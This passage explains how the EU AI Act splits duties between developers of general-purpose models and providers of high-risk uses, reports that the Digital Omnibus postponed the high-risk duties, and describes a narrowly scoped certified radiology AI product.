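El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. They say that lobbying by large AI companies led it to restrict some specialised models more than general ones, and they compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

The analogy is only partly fair, because the Act sets separate duties for models and for uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. A second set of duties, including risk management and human oversight, applies only to high-risk uses, such as hiring and many medical devices, whether the system is narrow or general. If the X-ray company built its reader on a general model, the model's developer would have the first set of duties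 and the company would have the second.

The high-risk duties will also apply later than the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For now, this weakens El-Mhamdi and colleagues' earlier complaint that the Act is harder on specialised systems.

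Medical devices in the EU already need certification under a separate law, and a fairly broad product has now passed. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and helps draft reports. One of its founders called it "generalist AI", but said the company had tested each finding separately against criteria set in advance. Doctors can't ask the software to look for findings outside that list, and this limit is a large part of why such testing was possible. The company doesn't yet have FDA clearance to sell the software in the United States.
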